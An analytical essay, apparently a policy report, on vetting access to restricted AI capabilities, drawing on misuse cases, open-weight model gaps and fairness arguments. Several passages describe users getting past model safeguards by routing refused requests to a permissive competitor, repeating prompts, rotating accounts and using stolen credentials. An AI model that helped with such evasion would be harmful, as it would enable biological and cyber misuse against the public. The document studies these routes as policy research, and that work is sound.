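People can also return to a company that has refused or banned them. Two independent attempts at each of the four companies would raise a harmful applicant's chance of getting in at least once to 1 − 0.95⁸, or 34%. Real second attempts aren't fully independent, since a company may recognise the applicant, but some users are good at avoiding this. Anthropic reported that one operator of a fake-news network in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts.

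Differences in capability can matter more than any of this. If one company's model is far ahead, approval elsewhere doesn't give a harmful applicant the same help. Only the leader's decision counts for the most dangerous work, so 5% of harmful applicants get access to the strongest model and 20% of legitimate ones are refused it, just as under one common decision. But if the leader is the company that wrongly approves 30% of harmful applicants, its competitors' careful vetting makes almost no difference to who gets the strongest model. Competitors' rules begin to matter too when their models catch up.

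Anthropic investigated a Russian-speaking criminal group that had already stolen access to several companies' existing AI models, yet tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model. All of these attempts failed, but they show that this group, at least, didn't consider the older models a full substitute.

One approval may give many people access. Anthropic found a reseller passing requests to Claude for more than a dozen unrelated customers. A company that wrongly approved such a reseller would admit all of its customers. Attackers can also avoid the application by stealing a legitimate customer's credentials, as one political hacker did for a month-long campaign. Better vetting of applicants doesn't stop this, but account security and monitoring can.

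### Evidence that users move between providers

The misuse reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google published in 2025 and 2026 include many cases of people using more than one company's AI. Their reasons for doing so varied.

Some users wanted different models for different tasks. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that more and more of the people the company banned appeared to be using several models. A probably Russian influence operation used ChatGPT to write prompts that seemed meant for other companies' video generators. A group of Chinese-language accounts used ChatGPT for work on phishing (tricking people into giving up passwords or other access) and also asked about automating it with the Chinese model DeepSeek. OpenAI couldn't confirm whether the group went ahead or, if it did, which model it used.

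A Chinese app studio divided its work in the same way. It ran more than 20 dating apps on which Claude played most of the people users thought they were meeting. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic counted more than 4,700 of these invented people, who talked to at least 25,000 users. Other companies' models suggested replies for the studio's human workers and made profile pictures. The case shows that people can combine providers, but it is weak evidence that they try other providers after a refusal, because nothing in it suggests that the studio brought in these models because Claude had refused the work.

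A scheme that needs two companies' tools fails if either company refuses, so it is less likely to succeed than one that needs approval from only one of them. But each company sees only part of the scheme and may find that part harmless. In the dating case, the conversations sent to Claude looked like ordinary role-play, and no single exchange revealed the fraud.

In other cases, the same people turned up at two companies. OpenAI shut down an influence operation in 2024, and the next year Anthropic exposed one that OpenAI linked to the same actor. Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) took this as a sign that the actor was using both companies' products. The timing fits a move to Claude after the actor lost access to ChatGPT, but the actor might have used both from the start. After OpenAI passed on a tip about repeat offenders on its own platform, Anthropic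 found an operation in Kenya that mass-produced political posts. A ban at OpenAI evidently hadn't ended the activity there or elsewhere.

The clearest example of switching to another company's model in response to refusals comes from biology. In May 2026, Anthropic investigated a platform that provided AI models to dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its service. Some of the scientists were planning to alter the chikungunya virus in ways that could make it spread more easily or escape the immune system. The platform's developers set it up to use a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse. They later tested the service to make sure these requests went to a more permissive model.

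Anthropic didn't claim that the scientists meant any harm, and research of this kind can lead to vaccines. But the case closely matches the assumption that a user needs only one company to agree. Trying another provider usually takes some effort, and here the software did it for the user. If any of several companies would answer a request, a service like this can find it, so the strictest company's refusal barely hinders the user.

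A case in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) is less certain. In October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who soon afterwards became prime minister. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead despite the refusal. The user's reports described a wider programme that ran Chinese models on its own computers, but OpenAI couldn't show that one of them had done the work ChatGPT refused. The programme also had hundreds of human staff, who might have written the plan themselves.

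People don't always choose the most permissive or most convenient provider. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) covers two operations, probably based in China, that used ChatGPT even though Chinese models were available and the operators had to disguise their location. OpenAI said it couldn't tell why they chose ChatGPT. They may have preferred the quality of its English or been used to the product. If quality matters that much, a lenient company with a poor model will attract fewer harmful users than the calculation implies.

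Each of these companies sees only part of an attacker's activity. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes criminals who planned to attack many organisations through a previously unknown flaw in a popular administration tool. Google was highly confident that they had used an AI model to find and exploit the flaw, but it didn't think the model was its own Gemini. It could study the finished attack but had no record of the criminals' requests or of any earlier refusal by another company.

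Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, which were only some of its bans in that period. The law firm Mishcon de Reya pointed out in *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* that more sophisticated attackers may deliberately use other providers or open-source models to avoid Anthropic's monitoring. Attackers who did so from the start would not be among the 832.

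The threat reports therefore support the basic assumption that a refusal or ban at one company often doesn't end a harmful project. But they can't provide the calculation's percentages, because Anthropic chose its cases for being notable rather than typical, and people who gave up after a refusal leave little to report.

Most of the users in these cases had ordinary accounts and had not applied for restricted capabilities. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable or Mythos models in the period it covered. Plenty of models could do many of the tasks, such as writing social media posts or debugging code, so changing provider was easy. It should be harder for someone who needs a capability that only one or two companies have.

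### Whether imperfect barriers still deter

A company with strict rules can object that the calculation counts only who eventually gets in. Some refused applicants will give up, and even if others find another provider, the refusal may delay them, cost them money, leave them with a worse tool or expose them to investigators.

These figures would change a lot if refused applicants gave up. Suppose harmful applicants try the four original companies one after another, and half of those still without access give up after each refusal. The share of them who get access falls from 18.5% to 9%. But if legitimate applicants give up at the same rate, 1,112 of them end up without access instead of 16.

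The best deterrents therefore put off harmful applicants more than legitimate ones. A long form or an expensive security key burdens everybody, and may burden an independent researcher more than a well-funded criminal. The risk that a company will pass evidence of a crime to the police should mainly worry people who are planning one.

A lenient company also weakens deterrence. If harmful applicants know which company wrongly approves 30% of them and apply there first, 33% get in even when half of those refused give up each time. That is only slightly below the 40% who get in when nobody gives up, because so many are approved before any refusal can discourage them.

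Blocking can still reduce the help that a persistent user gets. In another biology case, a researcher outside the United States spent weeks using Claude for work on bird flu, including plans to introduce mutations associated with spread between mammals. Anthropic's safeguards blocked this work on its stronger models, so the researcher used Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which were among its weakest. By Anthropic's own estimate, these models gave mainly clerical help with data analysis and study design, and much less than a stronger model would have given. The safeguards covered only Anthropic's models, and they would have achieved less if a competitor had offered a strong model without similar safeguards.

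A delay is more useful when others spend the time preparing a defence. A few months can let software makers repair the flaws that a new model can find, as Project Glasswing intended. A ban may also come too late. Anthropic banned a consultant who had used Claude to build a phone surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service, but the ban couldn't shut down the finished system, which ran on the customer's own computers with a model that Anthropic didn't control.

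Refusals can also lead a company to uncover related activity. Anthropic's filter blocked one grant application on the chikungunya virus, and staff who looked into the source of the request discovered the platform for life scientists. The company banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the networks that had hidden the users' location, and told the other affected AI companies, but the operator regained access within days.

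## What vetting achieves when open-weight models exist

Someone rejected by every AI company can still download an open-weight model. In the calculation above, such a model would count as a provider that approves everyone, though it is usually weaker than the models companies restrict. Once an open-weight model can do something dangerous, no company's vetting can stop a capable and determined person from using the model for that purpose. Vetting can only limit access to what the restricted models do better, and only until open-weight models catch up.

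### Why no vetting applies to downloaded weights

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer control who uses the model. The AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests AI models for the UK government, pointed out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that this loss of control is permanent, because people can copy the weights and pass them on. A developer that later discovers a serious danger can publish a safer version, but people can keep using the old one.

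The main safeguard that stays with the weights is refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests. Anyone who has the weights can often train the refusals away, and may not need to. AISI got past the occasional refusals of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro by repeating the request. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports that GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, declined most requests that had an openly malicious purpose. But it never refused in ten tasks that involved building an exploit with no stated bad intent.

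Z.ai released the more capable GLM-5.3 in August. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. They published this for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but CAISI's results for the previous model are consistent with this finding.

Many people use open-weight models through a hosting company instead of running the weights themselves. A host could vet its customers, but anyone it refused could try another host or rent computers and run the model directly.

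### How much a restricted model adds

The safety value of refusing someone access to a restricted model depends on how much more it can do than the best freely available one. Anthropic found little difference in capability on the tasks in the June dispute over Fable 5.

The difference can be large for harder tasks. In July 2026, AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shortly before its weights were due to be released. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) scored how far models got towards a working exploit for each of 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Kimi K3 scored 32%. The leading US models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3 never reached the most dangerous step, running the attacker's own code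 on the target, while the best models reached it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

An attacker who needed a finished browser exploit that month would have gained a lot from access to one of the leading models, but one who only wanted to reproduce a crash would probably have gained much less. The testers had switched off the US models' separate safeguards, so the results don't measure what an ordinary customer could do.

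The same institutes had the models attack a simulated company network, a job that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The two best closed models, which users can reach only through the developer's service, completed it in six and seven of ten.

An attacker can partly make up for low reliability by trying again. If each attempt with Kimi K3 had an independent 10% chance of success, 12 attempts would give about the same chance of at least one success as a single attempt with the best closed model. Retrying is fairly cheap. AISI put the cost of a full-length run at about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although the DeepSeek model was the weakest of these. Against a real company, though, failed attempts might set off alarms, and the simulation had no penalty for that.

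These results support strict access rules for writing exploits and running long attacks, where open-weight models were far behind in July. They give less reason to restrict tasks that open-weight models already do well, so a company has to keep checking what those models can do.

### The size of the gap

Researchers usually express the gap as a length of time. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counts back from the day a model's weights became public to the first day a publicly available closed model had reached the same score on an index of general ability. The research group Epoch AI measures the lag on its own index. CAISI matched GLM-5.2 with earlier US models of similar ability, and Digital Watch reported the centre's result for DeepSeek V4 in *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. AISI has tested for the gap in cybersecurity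 alone, and Barry more recently measured it for GLM-5.3 in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

| Ability | Open-weight model | Lag behind closed models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release, 93 days on December 3, 2026 | Raschka |
| General | Amazon Ergo | 175 days at release, 177 days on December 3, 2026 | Raschka |
| General | The most capable models since January 2026 | Four months on average | Epoch AI |
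| General | GLM-5.2 | About six months | CAISI |
| General | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About eight months | Digital Watch |
| Cybersecurity | GLM-5.2 | About four months | CAISI |
| Cybersecurity | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Four to seven months | AISI |
| Cybersecurity | GLM-5.3 | Six to seven months | Barry |

The results vary partly because of timing. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1, and its weights came out 64 days after Fable 5.1 did. This lag has grown by a day each day since and will keep growing until someone releases a better open-weight model.

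The measured gap also depends on which tests are used. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. One likely reason is that developers can prepare their models for public tests. GLM-5.2 may be an example. Z.ai described its coding ability as roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but it did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on a software test that CAISI had kept private.

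Open-weight models have also been further behind closed models on long tasks than on short ones. In AISI's tests, GLM-5.2 matched four-month-old closed models on short, specific hacking problems, but on a simulated network attack it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests. The security company Irregular reported a similar pattern in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. Kimi K3 had begun to solve attack scenarios that no publicly evaluated model could solve at the end of 2025, but the best closed models were still more reliable over a long operation.

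It isn't clear whether the cybersecurity gap is closing. AISI measured the gap at six to ten months for most of 2025 and four to seven in mid-2026, but it warned that open-weight models might not repeat the sudden jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. Barry's later figure is at the top of AISI's range. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, which would make the real lag longer than the public one.

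The evidence for biology is much thinner. The government assessments of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 don't estimate how far the models lag on biological tasks, and AISI cautions against applying its cybersecurity results to anything else. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the US models it tested, but it didn't check whether the answers were right. GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% on a set of graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, and Mythos Preview scored 92.9%, but an exam doesn't measure how well a model can guide someone through months of laboratory work. Without such a measurement, nobody can say with much confidence how much protection the strict biology rules provide.

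### Vetting as a way of buying time

If open-weight models will have a capability in six months, restricting it today keeps it from most attackers for no more than six months. AISI calls this delay preparation time for defenders. The restriction has limited influence on how soon open-weight models catch up. It may slow distillation, but Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, thought distillation was unlikely to be the main reason Chinese developers follow US companies so quickly.

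Suppose a developer finishes a model on January 1 that can find and exploit 1,000 serious flaws beyond the reach of any earlier model. It gives access only to vetted defenders, and an open-weight model with the same ability comes out on July 1, in line with Barry's measurement. The restriction pays off only if defenders finish a series of tasks in that time:

1. By the end of January, the developer has approved people who can examine the affected software, including the less famous parts of it.
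2. By the end of March, they have found the flaws, discarded false alarms and told the maintainers.
3. By the end of April, the maintainers have written and tested the fixes.
4. By the end of June, organisations have installed the updates, and have disconnected or replaced any equipment that can't take them.

Some protection is lost at each step between finding a flaw and updating users' machines. If defenders find 800 of 1,000 flaws, maintainers fix 600 of those and users install each fix on 90% of their machines, the restriction has removed 54% of the exposure (0.6 × 0.9). If users update only half of their machines, the figure drops to 30%, even with the same number of flaws found and fixed. If the open-weight model arrives after four months instead of six, the fixes will exist but few machines will have them. Wrongful approvals and stolen accounts can also give some attackers the capability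 before the open-weight model is released.

Anthropic's restriction of Mythos Preview, announced in April, is a real case of this kind. About four months later, Z.ai released GLM-5.3, which Fasano and colleagues describe as similarly strong at building complete exploits on its own. In the meantime, Project Glasswing's members found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. That is a lot of progress on the second task, but the figure doesn't show how many of the flaws had been fixed on users' machines by August.

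The last task may be the hardest, because publishing a fix shows attackers where the flaw is. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Mozilla had published for Firefox but not yet shipped to users. For about $1,000 in computing costs, the model worked out a flaw and built a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. The attack worked against six recent Firefox releases. So a maintainer who publishes a fix in March can't assume that users have until July to install it, because an attacker can already work backwards from the fix with a weaker, free model.

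There is also an argument that the time wasn't worth much. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) recalls writing a few weeks earlier that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had leaked in April. When he made that claim, GLM-5.3 had been out for over a month, and he saw little public evidence of unusual harm. He also points out that an exploit is only one part of an attack. An attacker using the Firefox flaw, for example, still has to get people to visit the page. After a wave of critical flaws came to light in October, Lambert mostly stood by his view but said he was nervous about it.

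His evidence is hard to interpret, because GLM-5.3 arrived after defenders had spent months using Mythos Preview to look for flaws in software. Attackers with an open-weight Mythos in April would have faced software that nobody had yet checked in this way. Few attacks in September could mean that the danger was overstated or that the defenders' head start prevented more.

Open-weight models can also be expected to match each advance in the closed models after a delay. On December 1, AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that these two OpenAI models, with their cyber safeguards turned off, had broken into its hardest simulated network in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol had never broken into it. The network had stronger security than the one in the Kimi K3 test and, unlike that one, no deliberately planted way in. If the gap is four to seven months from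 the date of the report, an open-weight equivalent would arrive between April and July 2027. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre responded on the same day with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, the centre wants organisations to expose fewer systems to the internet and install fixes within hours.

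A delay of this length probably helps less in biology than in software. A software maker can send a fix to millions of machines in a day, but developing, testing and distributing a vaccine takes much longer than the gaps in the table. A restriction might still give governments time for quicker measures, such as better screening of synthetic DNA orders.

### Moonshot's alternative: removing the skill from the model

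Moonshot tried to limit misuse without vetting anyone. When it announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, it said it had reduced the model's hacking ability before publishing the weights. According to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Moonshot had noticed that its models became better at exploiting flaws with more training. It traced this to security material in the general data and to security exercises in a later stage of training. For the open release, it removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

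The company then compared the released model with a version trained without these cuts. In each task, the model received a short hint and the source code and compiled program of software with a recently disclosed flaw, such as the Linux kernel. It then had to get its own code running on the target with the usual defences on. The uncut version solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, and the released version solved 81%. The released model's predecessor, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

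The removal raised the share of tasks the model failed from 9.5% to 19%. But the released model still solved well over twice as many tasks as Kimi K3, so the extra training added far more hacking ability than the removal took away.

Moonshot defends the release by saying that it doesn't want open weights to push the limits of hacking ability, and that K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. On Moonshot's own test, the rival open-weight model DeepSeek V4.1-Flash scored 85.7%. The released Kimi scored no higher, though the uncut version would have. If the test is a good guide, an attacker who already had the DeepSeek model gained little from Kimi's release. Maier points out that outsiders can't check the comparison, because the test is internal.

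Refusal training leaves a model's abilities in place, so users may find prompts that get around it. Removing the training data for a technique avoids this problem because no prompt can make a model use a technique it never learned. Someone with the weights, enough computing power and suitable data could still try to train the model to use it. Data removal also affects all users equally, so nobody is wrongly approved or refused, but a hospital's security team loses the same help as a criminal. A company that vets its users can give that team the full version of the model.

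A developer could combine vetting with data removal by publishing the weaker version and offering the stronger one on its own servers to approved users. It would still have to decide how much ability to leave in the published version. Moonshot's figure of 81% shows that a developer can reduce a skill and still release a powerful model.

### Open weights as a remedy for refused users

An open-weight model can be a real alternative for a legitimate user whom the companies have refused, because it doesn't require a passport, an employer or a supported country. AISI also lists benefits that matter to users who could pass vetting: they can keep their data private, adapt the model to their work, and rely on it without worrying that a provider will change or withdraw it. A hospital that can't accept Anthropic's 30-day data retention, for example, might prefer to run a weaker model on its own machines.

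Open-weight models can also do serious defensive work. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 had found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects, some of them about 40 years old, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026). Moonshot argues that free access helps teams that maintain old code, which rarely gets a security review. The best open-weight model is also similar in general ability to the closed ones. On launch day, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, compared with 58 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 53 for both Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, according to Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026).

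The independent researcher in the earlier example can't apply as an individual for help with writing exploits, so she might try an open-weight model. In July, the best ones often couldn't have written the exploits she needed, since Kimi K3 could not complete any browser exploits in the government test. By October, GLM-5.3 could build one from a published fix. Her tool is still weaker than the one available to a competitor at an approved firm, but it is much better than what she had in the summer.

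Running the largest models privately is expensive. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) gives the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro as 3 trillion parameters. Even compressed to half a byte each, they would need 1.5 terabytes of memory. An Nvidia H200, one of the data-centre chips that CAISI used to run GLM-5.2, has 141 gigabytes, so the weights alone would require eleven of them. She would also need to know how to set up the system and give the model the tools to test software.

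Renting is much easier. At launch, Moonshot charged $2 per million input tokens (pieces of text) and $10 per million output tokens, half the price of Opus 5.5. But she would be relying on another company, which would set its own rules, could see her unpublished findings, and could cut her off. With an open-weight model, she could at least move to a different host and keep using it.

All of this is just as useful to a criminal, and a well-funded group may get the hardware and technical skill more easily than she can. As the gap narrows, a wrongful refusal harms her less, but refusing the criminal also protects the public less. Someone who thinks open weights make strict vetting fair therefore has to accept that they also make it less effective.

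Open-weight models are also a late remedy for an organisation that every company has refused. It still benefits when vetted defenders fix the software that everyone uses, but nobody examines the programs it wrote for itself, such as a hospital's own booking system. Its staff can start checking those programs with an equally capable model only when one becomes free to download, and attackers get it the same day.

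## Whether unequal treatment by different companies is unfair

People who think AI companies have vetted them unfairly may have any of three complaints:

1. A researcher whom OpenAI refuses and Anthropic approves can object that the companies treated the same person differently.
2. A small hospital can object that the companies' criteria favour large or well-connected institutions.
3. Someone whom every company refuses can object that there is nowhere left to apply.

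Only the researcher is complaining about inconsistency itself. If all the companies adopted the same rules, that complaint would go away. The hospital would be no better off if the shared rules still favoured large institutions, and more people might be refused by every company.

### Different answers for the same person

People often describe fairness as treating like cases alike, but whether two cases are alike depends on the purpose of the decision. Suppose two equally skilled programmers apply for access, and one maintains software that runs on a billion phones while the other maintains a smaller project. They are alike if the company wants to equip skilled defenders, but not if it wants to protect as many people as possible. Two companies with these aims could each apply its own rule perfectly and still disagree about the programmer with the smaller project.

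Companies sometimes disagree because one of them has made a mistake. The philosopher Kathleen Creel and the law professor Deborah Hellman, writing about such mistakes in automated hiring and lending, argue that even an arbitrary decision doesn't usually wrong the person it affects, as long as only one organisation makes it. A lender that rejects good customers because of a useless test loses business, but it has no duty to its customers to run that business well. Creel and Hellman make an exception for bad reasons, such as race. They also accept that an organisation may wrong people who relied on criteria it had announced.

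That last exception could apply to vetting. If OpenAI refuses someone for a reason it never published, the applicant can fairly complain about having bought the required security key. But this complaint is about OpenAI's own announcement and would be just as strong if Anthropic had refused the same person.

The lender refuses people to protect its profits, while the AI company says it does so to protect the public. If turning a researcher away makes nobody safer, the researcher has a stronger complaint than the borrower, because the refusal doesn't serve the company's stated purpose. The complaint is still about that one company's accuracy, and it would stand even if competitors made the same mistake.

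How much a mistaken refusal matters depends on the alternatives. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025) reviews 80 papers on how equally good machine-learning models can reach different decisions about the same person. It finds arbitrary decisions more tolerable in hiring, where people can apply to other employers, than in law or medicine, where a person may get only one decision. A researcher who wants help with code review is in much the same position as a job applicant, but a bank that wanted a model as capable as Mythos Preview in early April 2026 had no other developer to turn to.

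### Reported exclusions in 2026

Within two weeks of the Mythos Preview announcement, European officials complained about the selection of users. According to Bloomberg's *Mythos Access Must Be Granted on Level Playing Field, Nagel Says* (2026), Joachim Nagel, the president of Germany's central bank, told a conference on April 21 that all relevant institutions should have access. He also wanted to prevent misuse, but thought leaving institutions out would distort competition. His colleague Michael Theurer, the bank's chief supervisor, was more concerned about security. In Reuters' *EU should seek access to Anthropic's Mythos, Bundesbank says* (2026), he urged European authorities to ask Anthropic or the Trump administration for access, because European banks needed the model to protect themselves and only some US banks had it.

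The European Commission met Anthropic for a technical briefing. The trade publication Banking Exchange reported that the Commission was looking for a way for European banks and companies to test their defences with the model. Payment Expert (2026) reported in May that George Osborne, who runs the OpenAI for Countries programme, had written to the Commission and member states to offer support.

Some of the complaints came from makers of operational technology, the computer systems that control physical equipment such as pumps and turbines. Nextgov/FCW's *Operational technology providers are feeling ‘annoyance’ at exclusion from Anthropic’s Mythos rollout* (2026) reports that these companies and their industry groups pressed for access to Mythos. They argued that Anthropic had focused on major technology and finance firms and left out a part of critical infrastructure that hackers often attack.

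A former employee of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency complained on behalf of the operators of such equipment. Their HSToday article, *Mythos Exposes a Bigger Problem in Critical Infrastructure Cyber Defense*, said that Project Glasswing did nothing for small water utilities, rural electric cooperatives, regional hospitals and mid-sized manufacturers. SecurityBrief Asia, a trade news site, pointed out that the large vendors in the project already had extensive bug-finding programmes, while smaller organisations faced the same change in risk without access.

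CISA was not among the first users. Anthropic had briefed the agency about the model, according to Axios' *Funding cuts, political battles muddy Trump's response to Mythos* (2026). In June, Defense One (2026) cited a report from the previous week that the agency was about to get access. Evidently, an important public role wasn't enough to secure a place in the first group. The analyst firm ABI Research considered it practical to start with the big software and security vendors because they could deal with the most damaging threats, but it expected the arrangement to increase their market power.

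Anthropic responded partly by adding users. It acknowledged that its first group had not represented several industries well, and in June it added organisations, including some from power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. It said it would next prioritise more infrastructure providers, maintainers of critical open-source software and safety testers, and that it intended to reach many more countries. Organisations still waiting could use Claude Security, which scans code and suggests fixes with the company's public models.

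At the start of the project, Anthropic also committed up to $100 million in usage credits for Mythos Preview and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations. The credits mattered because the model was expensive. Anthropic charged participants $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, so without credits, a small organisation would have needed a budget to use the model even if it had been invited.

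There is a good argument for approving large vendors first. When a vendor repairs a program that thousands of hospitals use, all of them benefit, including those that could never have run Mythos themselves. The former CISA employee said that many small operators have no security team that could use such a tool. Giving every rural hospital an account would treat them all equally without making them much safer. They would probably gain more from a supplier or public agency that did the work for them.

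But this argument works only if the approved vendors make the software that the excluded organisations use. A water utility couldn't benefit through its equipment supplier while the supplier was also waiting for access. The argument also doesn't fully explain the position of European banks. Anthropic said it chose partners by how much damage an attack on their software could do, and by that measure a large European bank is much like a large American one. Anthropic may have found it more practical to start with organisations it already knew, but that would be a matter of convenience rather than potential damage.

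Early access can also make later access easier. Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Pluralism*, discuss an imaginary society that gives all its rewards to warriors, chosen by a contest at age sixteen. The contest measures fighting ability accurately, but the children of warriors usually win because they have had better food and training. Something similar could happen in vetting. A firm with a powerful model can find more vulnerabilities and receive public credit for them, and Anthropic accepts a recent credit as one form of proof for Red Team Access. An equally talented firm without the model would have more trouble earning one. The rule could measure both firms' records accurately and still widen the gap between them.

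### Being refused by every company

Creel and Hellman think an arbitrary decision becomes serious when it affects a person's chances across a whole field. A borrower rejected by one lender's useless test can go to another lender, but may be unable to get a loan at all if most lenders use the same test, or different tests built from the same data. Such a large loss of opportunity needs a justification, and a useless test can't provide one. Even an accurate test may not be justified, because the lender's own interests may be too weak a reason to shut someone out of a whole field.

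By this reasoning, how serious an exclusion is depends on how much of the field it covers and how important the opportunities are. Access to a restricted capability matters less to most people than a job or a loan, though it matters more to a penetration tester whose clients expect them to have it. AI companies may also have a much better justification for excluding people than a lender does, since they are trying to prevent harm to others. That could justify every company refusing to help someone with work on a pandemic virus, but hardly with routine debugging.

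Jain and colleagues use the legal scholar Joseph Fishkin's idea of a bottleneck, a decision that people must get past to reach other opportunities. A bottleneck is severe if it affects many people and opportunities and is hard to get around. Jain and colleagues argue that severe bottlenecks need attention even when the rule behind them is legitimate, and that having several decision-makers is useful only if it gives more kinds of people a real chance. Since neither Anthropic nor OpenAI takes individual applications for help with writing exploits, an independent researcher who wants that help gains nothing from having two companies to choose from.

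Researchers can test whether organisations that share tools or data fail the same people. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) measured how often every model in a group failed the same individual, and divided this by how often it would happen if the failures were unrelated. A result of 1 means the failures coincide as often as chance would predict. In the earlier illustration with four companies, replacing independent decisions with one common decision would raise the figure for legitimate applicants from 1 to 125.

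Bommasani and colleagues first tested the effect of sharing training data. For example, they used US census records to train separate models to predict whether a person had a job, how their income compared with the poverty line, and whether they had health insurance. In one version, all three models learned from the same people's records. In the other, each learned from different people drawn from the same population. They repeated the comparison with German credit records and law-school data, using four types of model.

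Models that shared training data generally failed the same individuals more often, although there were exceptions. Average error rates were nearly identical with and without shared data, so checking only each model's accuracy would have missed the difference. The effect was also stronger for individuals than for racial groups. An AI company could therefore find that it approves people from every country at similar rates, yet overlook a particular person whom it and all its competitors refuse.

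The results were mixed when the models shared a foundation model, a large general model that developers adapt to particular tasks. To predict whether people in photographs were wearing earrings or a necklace, the researchers either adapted an existing image model or trained new models from scratch. The new models shared more failures than the adapted ones, contrary to the researchers' expectations, possibly because the new models were trained only on a narrow set of celebrity photographs, while the existing model had been trained on a much wider range of images. On language tasks, the overlap in failures depended on how the researchers adapted the shared model. It was largest when they left that model unchanged and trained only a simple final step for each task.

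These were prediction errors on research datasets, so they don't show how often AI companies refuse the same applicants. They do suggest that the effect of a shared component depends on how companies use it. If several companies used the same identity-checking firm and automatically rejected everyone who failed its check, a fault in that firm's software would shut people out of all of them. The fault would do much less harm if each company let applicants prove their identity in another way.

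### Where the comparison with hiring breaks down

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, dispute the claim that a common decision-maker excludes more people. Their main example is hiring. Suppose 100 people apply for 90 jobs. If all the employers rank the applicants in the same way, the first employer takes the top candidate, the next takes the runner-up, and so on until the jobs are filled and ten people are left without one. If each employer has its own ranking, ten people will still miss out, though they may be different people.

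They also work through a case with three candidates and two firms that each have one job. If the firms share a ranking, there are six possible orders, and a given candidate comes last in two of them. If each firm has its own ranking, there are 36 combinations, and the candidate gets no job in 12 of them. When every ranking is equally likely, the chance of missing out is one in three either way.

A common system can still be worse for a particular group. For example, if every available ranking puts one group or another at the bottom, a single shared ranking would exclude the whole group it puts last, while separate rankings might be biased against different groups and leave each of them some chance. But Hedden and Raghavan show that separate rankings can also exclude a whole group, even when none of them is extremely biased, because the group's members may narrowly miss out at every firm.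 Which system is riskier depends on the rankings' biases.

The numbers in the hiring example are equal only if the number of jobs is fixed. Hedden and Raghavan accept that if employers hired everyone who scored above a fixed threshold, more people would find work under varied rankings, since each person would have several chances to pass. They reply that this amounts to assuming there are more jobs. That is a good reply for employment, because using different software to read applications doesn't create vacancies.

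In many AI access programmes, though, the number of places can grow. Anthropic can approve another qualified person for Defense Access without taking it away from anyone else, as long as it has enough reviewers and computing power. The same is true of Daybreak Blue. In such programmes, a legitimate applicant wrongly rejected by one company may still be accepted by another, and a common rule of the same strictness would leave more legitimate applicants without any access. A common rule with a lower threshold could avoid this, so strictness matters as well as the number of decision-makers.

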